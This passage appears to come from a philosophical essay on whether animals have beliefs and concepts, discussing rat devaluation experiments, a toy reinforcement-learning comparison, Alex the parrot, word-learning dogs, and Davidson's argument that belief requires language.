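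A rat that has recently been ill might also be less inclined to do anything at all. Adams and Dickinson (1981) controlled for this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* by giving rats two foods, one earned by pressing and one free. In one experiment the foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food, so every rat had been ill and had come to dislike a familiar food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others in the unrewarded test, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. According to Nelson, the rats had earned only about 100 rewards, half of them for single presses and half for around nine presses each.

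The rats' behavior is hard to describe as merely learning how to act. They learned in one situation that pressing went with a certain food and in another that this food was disgusting. They then pressed less, which reflected both lessons, although nobody had trained them to do so.

### Habits

An earlier attempt had failed. In 1980 Christopher Adams trained rats for five days to press a lever for pellets, then gave them an aversion to the pellets. They still pressed as much as rats that liked the pellets. They pressed less once the lever delivered pellets again, which showed that they had acquired the aversion.

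Adams suspected that the amount of training mattered, and in 1982 he reported an experiment in which some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500, with one pellet for every press. After 100 pellets, rats that had come to dislike them pressed significantly less than the controls in the unrewarded test, but after 500 they pressed about as much. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it becomes less frequent when its reward is devalued, and a habit if it does not.

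Nelson describes further experiments by Adams which suggest that long experience of the food, as well as repeated pressing, helps turn pressing into a habit. Rats that pressed about 500 times for only 100 pellets still responded to devaluation if they did this over two days, but not if they did it over ten. Other rats received hundreds of free pellets over nine sessions before making most of their presses. Their pressing did not respond to devaluation, whereas rats that had pressed just as often without the free pellets did respond.

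Whether a rat stops working for spoiled food also depends on how it has been earning that food. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared rats that earned a pellet by making a certain number of presses with rats that earned one for the first press after a certain time. The first group pressed less once the pellets were devalued, and the second did not, even when the experimenters matched the chance that a press would produce a pellet or the time between pellets. On the timed arrangement, pressing faster brings hardly any extra food. Dickinson later proposed that an action stays goal-directed only while the animal experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets.

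An animal with a habit may still know what its action brings. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily shut down the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in rats that had been trained for a long time. The rats once again worked less for food that had lost its value. Their knowledge of the food had evidently survived the extra training but had stopped affecting what they did.

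### How well the overtraining result has held up

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports the classic pattern in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same early training, some mice had two days on a timed schedule and others had seven. Before each test, the mice drank their fill of either the flavour they had earned or the other one. The mice with two days of training pressed less when they were full of the earned flavour. Those with seven days pressed about equally after either. When free drinks came every 20 seconds and each press delayed the next one, the mice with seven days of training pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks. Suppressing activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain area linked to habits, made these mice sensitive both to being full of the earned flavour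 and to the delay caused by pressing.

Other rodent experiments have had different results. In the 1980s, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats on more than one action and more than one reward, and found that the actions remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* describes rats that showed no evidence of habit after extended training on a sequence of five responses. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found sensitivity to devaluation in the middle of training but not early or late, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which actions start out goal-directed and then become habits.

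Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, trained rats for 15 sessions on two levers that appeared alternately and earned different foods. Rats that could earn food about every 15 seconds received some 1,400 rewards and formed habits, while those that could earn it only about every 90 seconds received about 470 and remained goal-directed. The experimenters then changed how long each lever stayed available, so that the rats with the higher reward rate received fewer rewards in total, and both groups remained goal-directed. Neither a high rate of reward nor a large number of rewards produced habits by itself.

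The result has been especially hard to reproduce in people. In a 2009 study, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people practise pressing a key for a snack, then eat that snack until they were sick of it. Those who had practised for three days kept pressing, while those who had practised for one day cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining, including attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* adds three experiments, in which people with three days of practice slowed down just as much as others when pressing began to make the reward less likely.

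In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) used money instead of snacks, so that a "devalued" reward cost the participants something. Among 107 students, those who practised for three days were no less sensitive to devaluation than those who practised for one. A statistical analysis divided the students into a group that changed its behaviour a lot and one that changed it less. The more sensitive group included 40 of the 52 students with three days of practice and 31 of the 55 with one. Those who kept pressing also tended to rate the devalued reward as more pleasant. Some of them may have kept pressing because they still wanted it, or because they had misunderstood the instructions. A rat could likewise fail the test because it still quite likes its pellets.

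People may form habits that they can usually override. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that heavily practised people were more likely to revert to the practised response when they answered within about a second, but this effect mostly disappeared when they took two and a half to three seconds. Tests that give people plenty of time may therefore miss habits.

The overtraining result occurs under some conditions, but nobody can yet reliably predict how much training will produce it. Even so, animals often change a trained action when its outcome loses its value, and this finding matters more for Davidson.

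### Why belief and desire need two tests

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should credit an animal with acting on beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends both on what the animal has learned about its consequence and on how much the animal now wants that consequence. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett explains why the two conditions belong together in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991). We can tell from behaviour what an animal wants only if we know what it believes, and vice versa. A rat that presses a lever might want food and believe that pressing brings it, or it might want exercise and have no beliefs about food.

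Devaluation tests the part of Heyes and Dickinson's criterion that concerns desire. To test belief, experimenters change what the action does, for example by using an omission schedule, in which the action prevents food instead of producing it. Susan Hurley, a philosopher who used these experiments in her own account of animal reasons, compares two rat behaviours in *Making sense of animals*. A rat that has gone off its food soon stops approaching the place where it arrives, but rats keep approaching when doing so prevents the food from coming. Lever pressing, by contrast, falls when it no longer brings food. Approach therefore responds to what the food is worth but not to what approaching achieves, so it fails the criterion.

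Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that an animal might reasonably go on believing that an action works when it works only some of the time. Their example was chicks that kept running at a food bowl although the experimenter had arranged that they could reach it only by moving away. The chicks got food on about 30% of occasions, which might have been enough to sustain a false belief. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answered with the record of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal for food. When each peck cancelled the food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again and the pigeon resumed pecking, going through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have counted against the belief, but it restarted the pecking.

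Heyes and Dickinson also complained that people too readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and gave the example of sunflowers turning towards light. They proposed testing such explanations with experiments, stating in advance what result would count against them. Observing how well an animal manages in its normal surroundings won't help much, because evolution can make its behaviour there look rational whether or not it reasons.

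They did not treat a failure as conclusive. Suppose experimenters train hungry rats to work for sugar solution and then make them thirsty instead. The rats' pressing may stay the same, as if desire did not affect action. But it changes if the rats have previously tasted both the solution and dry food pellets while thirsty. Until they have had that experience, making them thirsty apparently changes their bodily state but not what they want to work for.

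### Whether the rat has a belief about the lever

A sceptic can explain the devaluation result by adding one more link to the old stimulus-response account. The lever makes the rat think of pressing, which brings the pellets to mind, and the thought of the pellets now makes the rat feel queasy, so it does not press. On this account the rat can associate pressing with pellets, as someone might associate a song with a holiday, without judging that pressing *produces* pellets.

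Some evidence suggests that a chain like this can respond to devaluation. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* reviews experiments in which rats came to prefer a flavour because it had been paired with sugar. After short training, rats already full of sugar lost the preference, but after long training they kept it. The preference showed the familiar change from sensitive to insensitive to devaluation, though the rats had learned no action to get sugar.

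Heyes and Dickinson's other test makes the simplest version of this objection less convincing. If pressing merely called up the idea of food, it is not obvious why an omission schedule would affect pressing differently from approaching. But a sceptic can reply that the association between pressing and food weakens when the two stop occurring together. It is then very hard to find a result that an elaborate enough chain of associations cannot explain. The dispute is now about what such a chain would have to be like before we could call it a belief that pressing brings food.

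Davidson would have asked whether what the rat has learned has the form of a proposition. The rat might instead have something more like a route on a map, which can guide it well or badly but contains no claim that the rat could doubt. Devaluation experiments do not rule this out, because they show that the rat can combine two pieces of information but not that it can consider whether one of them is wrong.

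Rats that have been put off a food sometimes do less of only one of the actions that earned it. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. After a single session in which this earned sugar solution, half the rats immediately got an injection of lithium, which makes rats ill. The other half got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others did, but as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness also did less of the first action.

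If the rats had reasoned that the sugar made them ill and that the two actions led to sugar, they should have cut back on both straight away. Their failure to do so counts against the view that rats reason this way. It counts less against the view that they have desires, since people also sometimes discover that they have gone off a dish only when they next taste it. Adams and Dickinson's rats had several chances to discover this because they encountered the spoiled food more than once. Rescorla later found that a single illness affected lever pressing and chain pulling even when the rats had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that this happened because his rats did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, so lever pressing and chain pulling came closer to the food.

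Hurley took such unevenness as a reason to loosen the connection between having reasons and having concepts. She accepted that full conceptual abilities let a thinker take information apart and reuse the parts anywhere. The British philosopher Gareth Evans made this a condition of thought, which he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is kind must also be able to think that Anna is kind and that Ben is tall. Hurley thought a creature could act for its own reasons without this general ability, as long as it could recombine ends and means, by trying another way to get the same thing or using the same action to get something else.

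Hurley gave the example of a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, works out that A dominates C, and uses this to decide how to behave towards them. The same monkey may know that tree A has more fruit than tree B, and B more than C, yet be unable to work out that A has more than C. Hurley offered this only as a possibility, but it illustrates what she called "islands of practical rationality". Rats seem to have even smaller islands, since a change in the food's value can affect one action and not another.

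Hurley also accepted Davidson's demand that the creature be able to make mistakes. A thermostat adjusts its output to reach a target, but we cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it is pursuing one target badly or another one well. She thought that more flexible control, together with a history that gives the creature's abilities a function, would probably settle this for an animal. Like Millikan, she relied on evolution to supply a standard. She admitted that she had no conclusive argument, but pointed out that Wittgenstein's problem about rules arises for people too, so possessing concepts does not obviously solve it.

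This seems to describe the rat better than either flatly denying that it has beliefs or crediting it with full belief. The rat combines its knowledge of what pressing the lever brings with a new dislike that it acquired elsewhere. A routine for pressing a lever would not do that, which counts against a reply Davidson could make, that Hurley has only described a richer kind of knowing how. Whether we say that the rat has a crude concept of the food or none is largely a choice of notation, as Hurley said of her own terms.

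### Two programs in the same test

The difference between habits and goal-directed actions is easy to see in some computer programs that use reinforcement learning. These programs try actions, receive numbers as rewards and change their behaviour to get more reward. A model-free program stores a value for each action, while a model-based program stores the outcome of each action and the value of each outcome, and uses them to calculate an action's value when it has to choose.

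Suppose each program can press a lever for a pellet worth 1 or pull a chain for sugar water worth 0.6. The stored-value program begins with both actions at 0. After each attempt it corrects the value Q of the action it took by half of the error:

Q(new) = Q(old) + 0.5 × (reward − Q(old))

This is the same kind of error correction that Soto and Wasserman used for pigeons. Over four presses, the lever's value rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and about 0.94. After four pulls, the chain's value is about 0.56. The program therefore presses the lever, but it has kept no record that the lever gave pellets.

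The planning program has learned that the lever always brings a pellet and the chain always brings sugar water. It calculates the value of an action by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its worth and adding the results. The lever's value is 1 × 1 = 1 and the chain's is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so this program also presses the lever.

Now we spoil the pellets while neither program can act. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates this step by changing the food's reward from 1 to −1, and we use the same values.

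| | Stored-value program: lever | Stored-value program: chain | Its choice | Planning program: lever | Planning program: chain | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 0.94 | 0.56 | lever | 1 | 0.6 | lever |
| After the pellets are bad | 0.94 | 0.56 | lever | −1 | 0.6 | chain |

The planning program passes the test at its first choice, but the stored-value program fails. If the lever gives nothing, one press lowers its stored value from 0.94 to 0.47, and the stored-value program switches to the chain. A copy whose pellets were still good would do the same, so experimenters have to compare animals with controls rather than just look for a drop in pressing. If the lever gave a spoiled pellet, one press would lower its value to about −0.03, much as Adams's overtrained rats pressed less once the pellets came back.

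The stored-value program gives a different result on an omission schedule, where a third action, waiting, brings good pellets and pressing brings nothing. The program soon learns to wait, although it still stores nothing about pellets. A rat's approach to food shows the opposite pattern, responding to devaluation but not to omission. Heyes and Dickinson were therefore right to ask for both tests. A planning program that keeps its records up to date can pass both.

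Many researchers explain habits by supposing that animals have something like both programs and that control shifts between them. According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, a key test of such models has been whether they reproduce the effect of long training. But that effect is unreliable, especially in people, so a model that always produces it may fit the textbook account better than it fits animals' actual behavior.

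It would be odd to say that the planning program in this example wants sugar water, because it consists of two short lists and some multiplication that anyone could do on paper. Yet one of its records functions as a belief and another as a desire, and the two combine as Heyes and Dickinson required. But Heyes and Dickinson offered their criterion as necessary for crediting an animal with beliefs and desires, so they were not committed to crediting everything that meets it.

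A pellet does nothing for the program. Hunger and illness change how much a rat wants its food, and how much the rat likes the food affects whether it approaches and eats it, as well as whether it presses. In the program, a pellet's worth is a number that we chose and later replaced, and it affects only one comparison. We could add a battery that pellets recharge and let the program learn their worth from the battery's charge. This would make the program more like Davidson's robot, but he did not count even the robot's mistakes as its own.

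Hurley and Dretske give a reason to think he went too far. If a program learned a record from its own attempts, and the record now guides it because it was accurate, that record can be wrong by a standard the designer did not set for each record. A program that had learned thousands of such records, and could use them for goals it had never pursued before, would have a much better claim to desires than one with a lever, a chain and two numbers. Spoiling the pellets would not distinguish the two programs, because both would stop pressing.

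## Parrots and dogs that use words

Davidson thought that no creature could have thoughts without language, so an animal that uses words looks like a better test of his view than a rat, which cannot tell anyone what it expects a lever to do. The American philosopher Robert Brandom (2016), in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, thinks that using words would not by itself show that an animal has concepts. He imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. He holds that the parrot would not have the concept of red even if its squawks were as reliable as a person's reports.

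### Labelling and describing

Brandom points out that a lump of iron also sorts its surroundings, by rusting in some and not in others. The parrot's sorting is learned and much finer, but the parrot infers nothing from its squawk. Someone who calls a tomato red can infer that it is coloured and that it is not green all over, and would accept "it's scarlet" as a reason to call it red. On this inferential account, which Brandom takes from an earlier American philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars, we grasp a concept by knowing in practice what follows from it, what supports it and what it excludes.

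People can be in the parrot's position too. Brandom imagines a wand with a light that goes on whenever it points at something "grivey". We test it and find that doorknobs and cats are grivey but window shades and dogs are not. We could soon apply the word without error, but we would have no idea what we had learned about cats. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are just as uninformative until we learn that the owner put red on the boxes to throw away and green on the ones to keep. The stickers then describe the boxes, because we can draw conclusions from them about what to do with each box.

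On Brandom's account, nobody can have only one concept, because grasping "red" takes some grasp of "coloured" and "green". Davidson reached a similar conclusion about snakes. Neither gives a fixed list of the connections a thinker must make.

On Brandom's account, a toddler who calls red things red, and can do nothing else with the word, is only labelling them. Brandom does not mind if others call the labels used by infants and animals concepts, as long as they don't then credit the labels with what only descriptions can do. He also denies that labels become descriptions by being learned or combined. A parrot with one squawk for things that are both red and round would just have a compound label.

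But the attic example would count more animals as having concepts than Brandom seems to want. The consequence of a red sticker is an action, and he accepts that fleeing from a thing or eating it can be a practical consequence of how one has classified it. Rats that had learned that a food made them ill, and so pressed less for it, came quite close to drawing this kind of consequence. Brandom excludes them by also requiring that a thinker take part in a social practice of making claims and giving reasons for them. If John says that the traffic light is red, he commits himself to its being red, and others can ask him how he knows. We can also learn that something is red from the parrot's squawk, but only as we might learn it from a photocell.

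### Alex

Irene Pepperberg, an American scientist, began working with an African grey parrot named Alex in 1977. By the mid-1980s he could name more than 80 objects in English. He learned by watching two people. One held up an object and asked the other about it, then handed it over if the answer was right or scolded the other person if it was wrong. The two swapped roles and let Alex join in.

Pepperberg (1987), in *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, describes a test that required more than naming a colour. An examiner showed Alex two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" For a green wooden triangle and a blue wooden triangle, the right answer to "What's different?" was "color". The other possible answers were "shape" and "mah-mah", his word for matter, which took nine months to teach. The training objects were all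 red, green or blue, triangular or square, and made of wood or rawhide.

The tests ran from February 1984 to April 1986, with about one to four questions a week. After an error, the examiner repeated the question until Alex got it right, so his first answers are the best measure of his accuracy.

| Test | Right at the first attempt | Expected from guessing among the three words |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of familiar kinds of object | 69 of 99 (69.7%) | 33% |
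| Pairs with unfamiliar objects or combinations | 79 of 96 (82.3%) | 33% |
| Pairs for which two answers were right | 49 of 55 (89.1%) | 67% |

Alex had no names for some of the colours, shapes and materials in the unfamiliar pairs, so he could not have been working from a list of names he knew. Pepperberg suggests that he did better on these pairs because he received the objects as his reward, and new ones were more interesting to chew.

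The pairs with two right answers addressed a weakness in the other tests. When Pepperberg asked Alex "What's different?", the two objects usually differed in only one of three respects, and when she asked "What's same?", they usually matched in only one. A bird could therefore ignore the question and name whichever respect stood out from the other two. So Pepperberg sometimes asked "What's same?" about a yellow wooden triangle and a blue one. Ignoring the question would have led Alex to say "color", the only wrong answer of the three. He was right 89% of the time on such pairs, so he was evidently using the question.

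Pepperberg took several precautions against cueing. The examiners had never trained Alex on this task, and a student who took no part in the testing chose the questions and pairs. Each session included only one or two of these questions among others such as "How many?" Pepperberg sat in a corner with her back to Alex and repeated aloud what she heard him say. She did not know what he was looking at, so she had no correct answer in mind that could influence what she heard.

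But the examiner could see the objects and knew the answer, a condition Pfungst had to remove to expose Hans. In *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, the philosopher Erik Nelson (2019) reports that Pepperberg tried hiding the objects from the examiner in a box, but that it was hard to keep a bird's attention that way. Hans only needed a signal to stop tapping, whereas Alex would have needed a different signal for each word, so cueing is much less likely in his case but still possible.

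Alex may also have been an exceptional bird. *Abstract concept formation in African grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* reports that four other greys, trained with only eight cards, could match completely new pictures by colour, shape or number. Those birds chose cards instead of speaking, so the result supports Alex's grasp of sameness more than his use of words.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, objected to the whole interpretation. He had taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim and concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers. In Smith (1999), *A Thinking Bird, or Just Another Birdbrain?*, he calls Alex's performance "a rote response" and says that an external stimulus guides every answer. Terrace holds that thinking involves information that is not in front of you. Pepperberg countered that Alex answered "yellow" when asked the colour of corn with no corn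 in sight, but he could have learned that one answer by often hearing the two words together.

Alex's requests are better evidence against Terrace. He asked for things he did not have, with phrases such as "I want cork", and Pepperberg found that he wanted what he asked for about 75% of the time. If someone brought the wrong thing, such as a nut instead of a cork, he usually said "no" and asked again, so something about the cork must still have been guiding him.

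### How much inference Alex's answers show

Brandom's imagined parrot reliably names a colour. Alex could also name an object's colour and then its shape, but Nelson concedes that this would not impress Brandom, because one answer does not follow from the other. Nelson thinks Alex's answers about number are better evidence of concepts.

Nelson builds on the German logician Gottlob Frege's observation that "How many?" has no answer until we know what to count. Someone holding a pack of cards could be counting cards or packs. To answer "How many green wood?" about a mixed tray, Alex had to pick out the things that were both green and wooden and then apply a number to that group. Nelson concludes that a number word depends on a link to another concept.

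Alex could also match a number word to a group of objects. When he saw several groups mixed together and heard a question such as "What color is four?", he had to find the group of four and name its colour. He was right 87.9% of the time and made no errors in his first ten trials, although nobody had trained him on the task. This matters because it is possible to use a number word correctly without understanding it. Some children can say how many marbles there are but cannot hand over that many when asked.

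Nelson's argument is good evidence that Alex understood number words, but Brandom could reply that picking out what is both green and wooden may only require a compound label, and that finding the colour of the group of four may be a search that ends in another label. Brandom's parrot lacked any sense that "That's red" excludes "That's green", and neither number task tests directly for that sense.

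Alex's use of "none" comes closer to showing that he had a concept. He had learned to say it when two objects had nothing in common or did not differ. Later, when he was asked "What color is five?" and there was no group of five, he said "none", though he had not been trained to use the word for numbers. Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, reports a similar result for size. After learning to answer "What color bigger?" and "What color smaller?" with three sets of objects, Alex answered correctly about objects of new sizes, shapes and materials. When the two objects were the same size, he said "none", again without training, as someone would who understood that neither was bigger.

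He might instead have learned a more general and less logical habit of saying "none" whenever he looks for an answer and doesn't find one. This habit would still be useful, since it applies to questions about colour, number and size, but it would not show that he treated one claim as ruling out another.

Jennifer Hudin, in *Did Alex Have Language?*, goes further and argues that Alex met Davidson's conditions for having a language. Pepperberg avoided calling his speech language and described its syntax as very simple. Pepperberg's caution seems right, because Davidson requires something like "all" and "some". Alex used the related word "none", but as a complete answer. To meet Davidson's requirement, he would need to use it in claims, such as that none of the keys is green, and treat those claims as bearing on what he says about each key.

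### Dogs that fetch toys by name

Some dogs understand many spoken words. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported tests of Rico, a border collie in Germany who knew the names of more than 200 objects. Rico's owner asked him to fetch objects by name from another room, and he brought the right one 37 times out of 40. Rico could not see anyone while he was in that room, so he could not have used the kind of cue that Hans used.

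The experimenters then put one new object among seven familiar ones. They first had the owner ask for a familiar object, to check that Rico did not just grab whatever was new. When Rico heard a name that was new to him, he brought the new object in 7 of 10 sessions. He seems to have chosen it by exclusion, since the other objects already had names. When tested on six of these new names a month later, he still picked the right object for three.

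Rico's success is promising because exclusion is one of the relations that Brandom asked for, but he could have succeeded without the thought that a thing with one name can't also have the other. If each familiar object was strongly linked to its own name, he might have responded to an unfamiliar name by going to the object with the weakest link to any name. The psychologist Paul Bloom raised a different doubt, which was that Rico might not have been able to separate the sound "sock" from fetching. A child understands "sock" as a word for socks, and can use it to ask for one or to point out that one is missing.

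John Pilley and Alliston Reid addressed that doubt with another border collie, Chaser, in a 2011 paper. In three years of intensive training she learned the names of 1,022 toys, and she got at least 18 right whenever they tested her on 20. They then combined three commands (to take a toy, paw it or nose it) with the names of three toys, in random order. Chaser did the right thing to the right toy, so the names were not just parts of an order to fetch. She also learned "ball" and "Frisbee" as words for groups of toys, though each toy also had its own name.

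Claudia Fugazza and colleagues in Budapest have since studied more of these dogs, which they call Gifted Word Learners. In a 2025 experiment, they tested whether the dogs would apply a word to new toys based on what the toys were for. Popular Science's *Dogs can learn and remember how toys work* describes how the dogs, at home with their owners, first learned one word for toys used for pulling and another for toys used for fetching. The owners then played pulling or fetching games with new toys, without saying "Pull" or "Fetch", according to Refractor. When the owners later asked for a Pull or a Fetch, the dogs chose the appropriate new toys more often than chance.

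ELTE's *Dogs can extend word meanings to new objects based on function* (2025), an account from Fugazza's university, contrasts extending a word to things with the same function with extending it to things that look alike. The difference is important because a pigeon that pecks at a new photograph of a tree can rely on the tree's resemblance to other trees, but these dogs had to use what they had learned about each toy by playing with it.

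A chain of associations might still explain how a dog applies a word to a new toy. The dog associates the word with tugging and tugging with the new toy, so it comes to associate the word with the toy. The pigeons that treated people and flowers as one group had also grouped things that look nothing alike. An owner could test for the kind of consequence that interests Brandom by handing a dog an unfamiliar toy, calling it a Pull, and seeing whether the dog tries to tug it. If it does, the dog would be learning something about the toy from the word, as we learned something about the box from the red sticker.

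Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2026) report in *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels* that a small group of these dogs learned the names of objects by overhearing people, as children can at 18 months. This further weakens Bloom's doubt, because nobody was telling the dogs to fetch the objects when they heard the names, but it does not show that the dogs took the names to have consequences.

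### Recombining thoughts

Chaser's ability to carry out different commands with different toys resembles the ability Evans required in the generality constraint, which came up in connection with Hurley's rats. Under that constraint, a dog that can think that the ball is in the shed and that the rope is wet must also be able to think that the ball is wet and that the rope is in the shed.

| | is in the shed | is wet |
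|---|---|---|
| The ball | can think this | must also be able to think this |
| The rope | must also be able to think this | can think this |

The constraint holds because a thinker whose thought has parts should be able to reuse those parts in other thoughts. If a dog could think that the ball is in the shed but could never think that anything else was there, we would have no reason to say that it had one idea of the ball and another of being in the shed. It might have a single state that makes it go to the shed, much as some of Wright's pigeons had learned each display of cartoons as a whole.

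With three commands and 1,022 names, Chaser could in principle follow 3 × 1,022 = 3,066 orders after learning only 1,025 words. That is too many orders for anyone to train separately. But "paw the ball" is an order, and Evans was writing about thoughts that something is so. Chaser's success shows that she could separate the toy from the action. We would need other evidence that she could think of the toy as wet or as being in the shed.

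Alex's recombinations were closer to descriptions. He could label a green wooden object or a yellow rawhide pentagon even when the combination was new to him. Nelson also mentions that Alex once asked for "rock corn", a phrase nobody had taught him, and ate the dried kernel the researchers gave him. Pepperberg was careful not to read too much into such phrases, because a bird that often puts words together will sometimes hit on a combination that makes sense.

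The American philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009) that conceptual thought requires more than freely recombining representations. An animal's representations might do this and yet occur only when something in front of it triggers them. She proposed that a thinker must also entertain many of these combinations when it is not confronted with what they represent. For example, a person sitting in the kitchen can wonder whether the ball is in the shed.

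Camp did not think that an animal needs language to think about what is not in front of it. An animal that works out how to get something it does not have must represent a situation that does not yet exist, so its thinking is partly free of its immediate surroundings. Language extends this freedom enormously, because a speaker can consider almost any combination of ideas for no practical purpose. By this standard, Rico showed a little of this freedom when he kept a name in mind on the way to the next room, and Alex showed rather more when he turned down a nut because he wanted cork. Both wanted something at the time, however, and neither case shows an animal considering a possibility that made no difference to what it was going to do.

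In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, a chapter in a collection edited by Lurz (2009), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that the generality constraint, read strictly, demands too much. If having a concept meant being able to combine it with every other concept one has, people might fail too, since it is not obvious that anyone can really think that a prime number is wet. Evans himself exempted predicates that do not suit their subject, but once we allow exceptions, we need a reason not to allow more for a bee. Carruthers proposed that a thinker need only be able to combine each concept with some others. A bee would pass if it can represent nectar as being in one direction and then in another, and can represent other things in those directions.

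Carruthers is right that no thinker can form every combination of its concepts, but his weaker requirement is very easy to meet. A bee that could only combine a few things with a few directions would meet it, and so would a simple program that stored the same information. Camp's second condition is useful here because it covers what a creature can do with its combinations as well as how many it can form. Carruthers also considers reserving "genuine thought" for slow, reflective human thinking and calling the rest "proto-thought". He argues instead that, from the standpoint of cognitive science, the distinctively human kind consists of "mere faux-thoughts".

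### Whether concepts come in degrees

Recombination comes in degrees. Chaser could handle more combinations than most dogs, but far fewer than a child who can say that the ball is wet, lost or Anna's. Independence from the stimulus also comes in degrees, since a dog may keep a toy in mind for seconds and a person for years. Neither measure has an obvious point at which concepts begin, and if we choose one, we should expect to find animals on both sides of it.

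A London Review of Books review of Brandom's earlier book *Articulating Reasons* describes him as looking for a single, all-or-nothing feature that separates us from parrots and thermostats. Yet Nelson quotes him as writing in 1994 that conceptual abilities are "not an all-or-none affair". These are compatible if thinkers can master more or fewer inferences, but either do or do not take part in giving and asking for reasons. But children join in that practice gradually. Adults correct a two-year-old's words and ask her "How do you know?" long before she has any good answers.

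Brandom thinks that the practice grew out of something simpler. He imagines a tribe that beats anyone who enters a certain hut without showing a leaf from a rare tree. The leaf has become a licence to enter, although nobody has stated a rule. Alex's trainers similarly treated his answers as correct or incorrect when they scolded him for "wood" and rewarded "green wood", and he watched them do the same to each other. Brandom would ask whether Alex ever treated anyone else's answers this way, or only learned which of his own answers brought him the object.

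Brandom also asks whether African greys could use conditionals, which he treats as a question for animal psychologists. Someone who says "If it's green, it isn't ripe" considers the possibility that a thing is green without claiming that it is. Brandom regards this as a stage beyond describing, so a parrot that couldn't use conditionals could still have concepts of the more basic kind.

An incident in Pepperberg's laboratory may bear on the more basic kind. Nelson reports that examiners sometimes mistakenly scolded a bird for a correct answer, and that one bird would then repeat the answer, although its training encouraged it to try a different one after a scolding. The bird may have been standing by its answer, or it may just have been stuck. To find out, examiners could give the bird new evidence against its answer, instead of another scolding, and see whether the answer changes.

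## Chimpanzees that change their minds

Davidson held that a believer must understand that its beliefs can be false, and that only a creature with language can understand this. On his view, a parrot that repeats its answer after a scolding isn't standing by a belief, because it has none. In October 2025, researchers working in Uganda reported that chimpanzees often give up a choice when they learn that the evidence for it was bad, which looks close to the understanding that Davidson thought required language.

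### The argument from surprise

Davidson's argument has three premises:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes. Few philosophers would dispute that attitudes like hope depend on belief, since someone who hopes the corner shop is open must at least believe there is a shop. The other two premises are much more controversial.

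Davidson argued that anyone who has beliefs also has the concept of belief. *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds* (Parellada, 2021) quotes an example he used to defend this claim. Suppose Davidson believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty. He now believes that his earlier belief was false. A loud bang can startle a creature that was expecting nothing, but surprise in Davidson's sense requires noticing a contrast between what one believed and what one now finds. Noticing that contrast means having a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson thought that anyone with beliefs could be surprised in this way about something.

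Davidson gave less support for the claim that the concept of belief requires language. People who talk to each other discover that they disagree about the same thing, and so learn that at least one of them is wrong. Davidson needed to show that only language could teach them this, and he admitted that he did not know how to prove it. He used triangulation to try to make it plausible, but the two observers in his example, who are hiding from a lion, don't need to speak.

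### What having the concept of belief might mean

Roskies accepts that the conclusion follows if "the concept of belief" means the same thing throughout the argument, but says that no single meaning seems to make all the premises true.

Psychologists have a standard test for the concept of belief, if having that concept means understanding that someone else can be wrong. A child watches a boy put chocolate in a cupboard and leave the room, and then sees his mother move it to another cupboard. The child has to say where the boy will look for it. Most children do not answer correctly until they are about four. But two- and three-year-olds already tell people what they think, for example that the ball is under the bed, so they seem to have beliefs before they have the concept of belief. Some psychologists object that the test requires too much language and self-control, and that infants who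 cannot yet talk pass simpler versions based on where they look. If so, the concept does not require language. Attempts to repeat the infant results have had mixed success, but one of Davidson's premises fails whether or not those results hold up.

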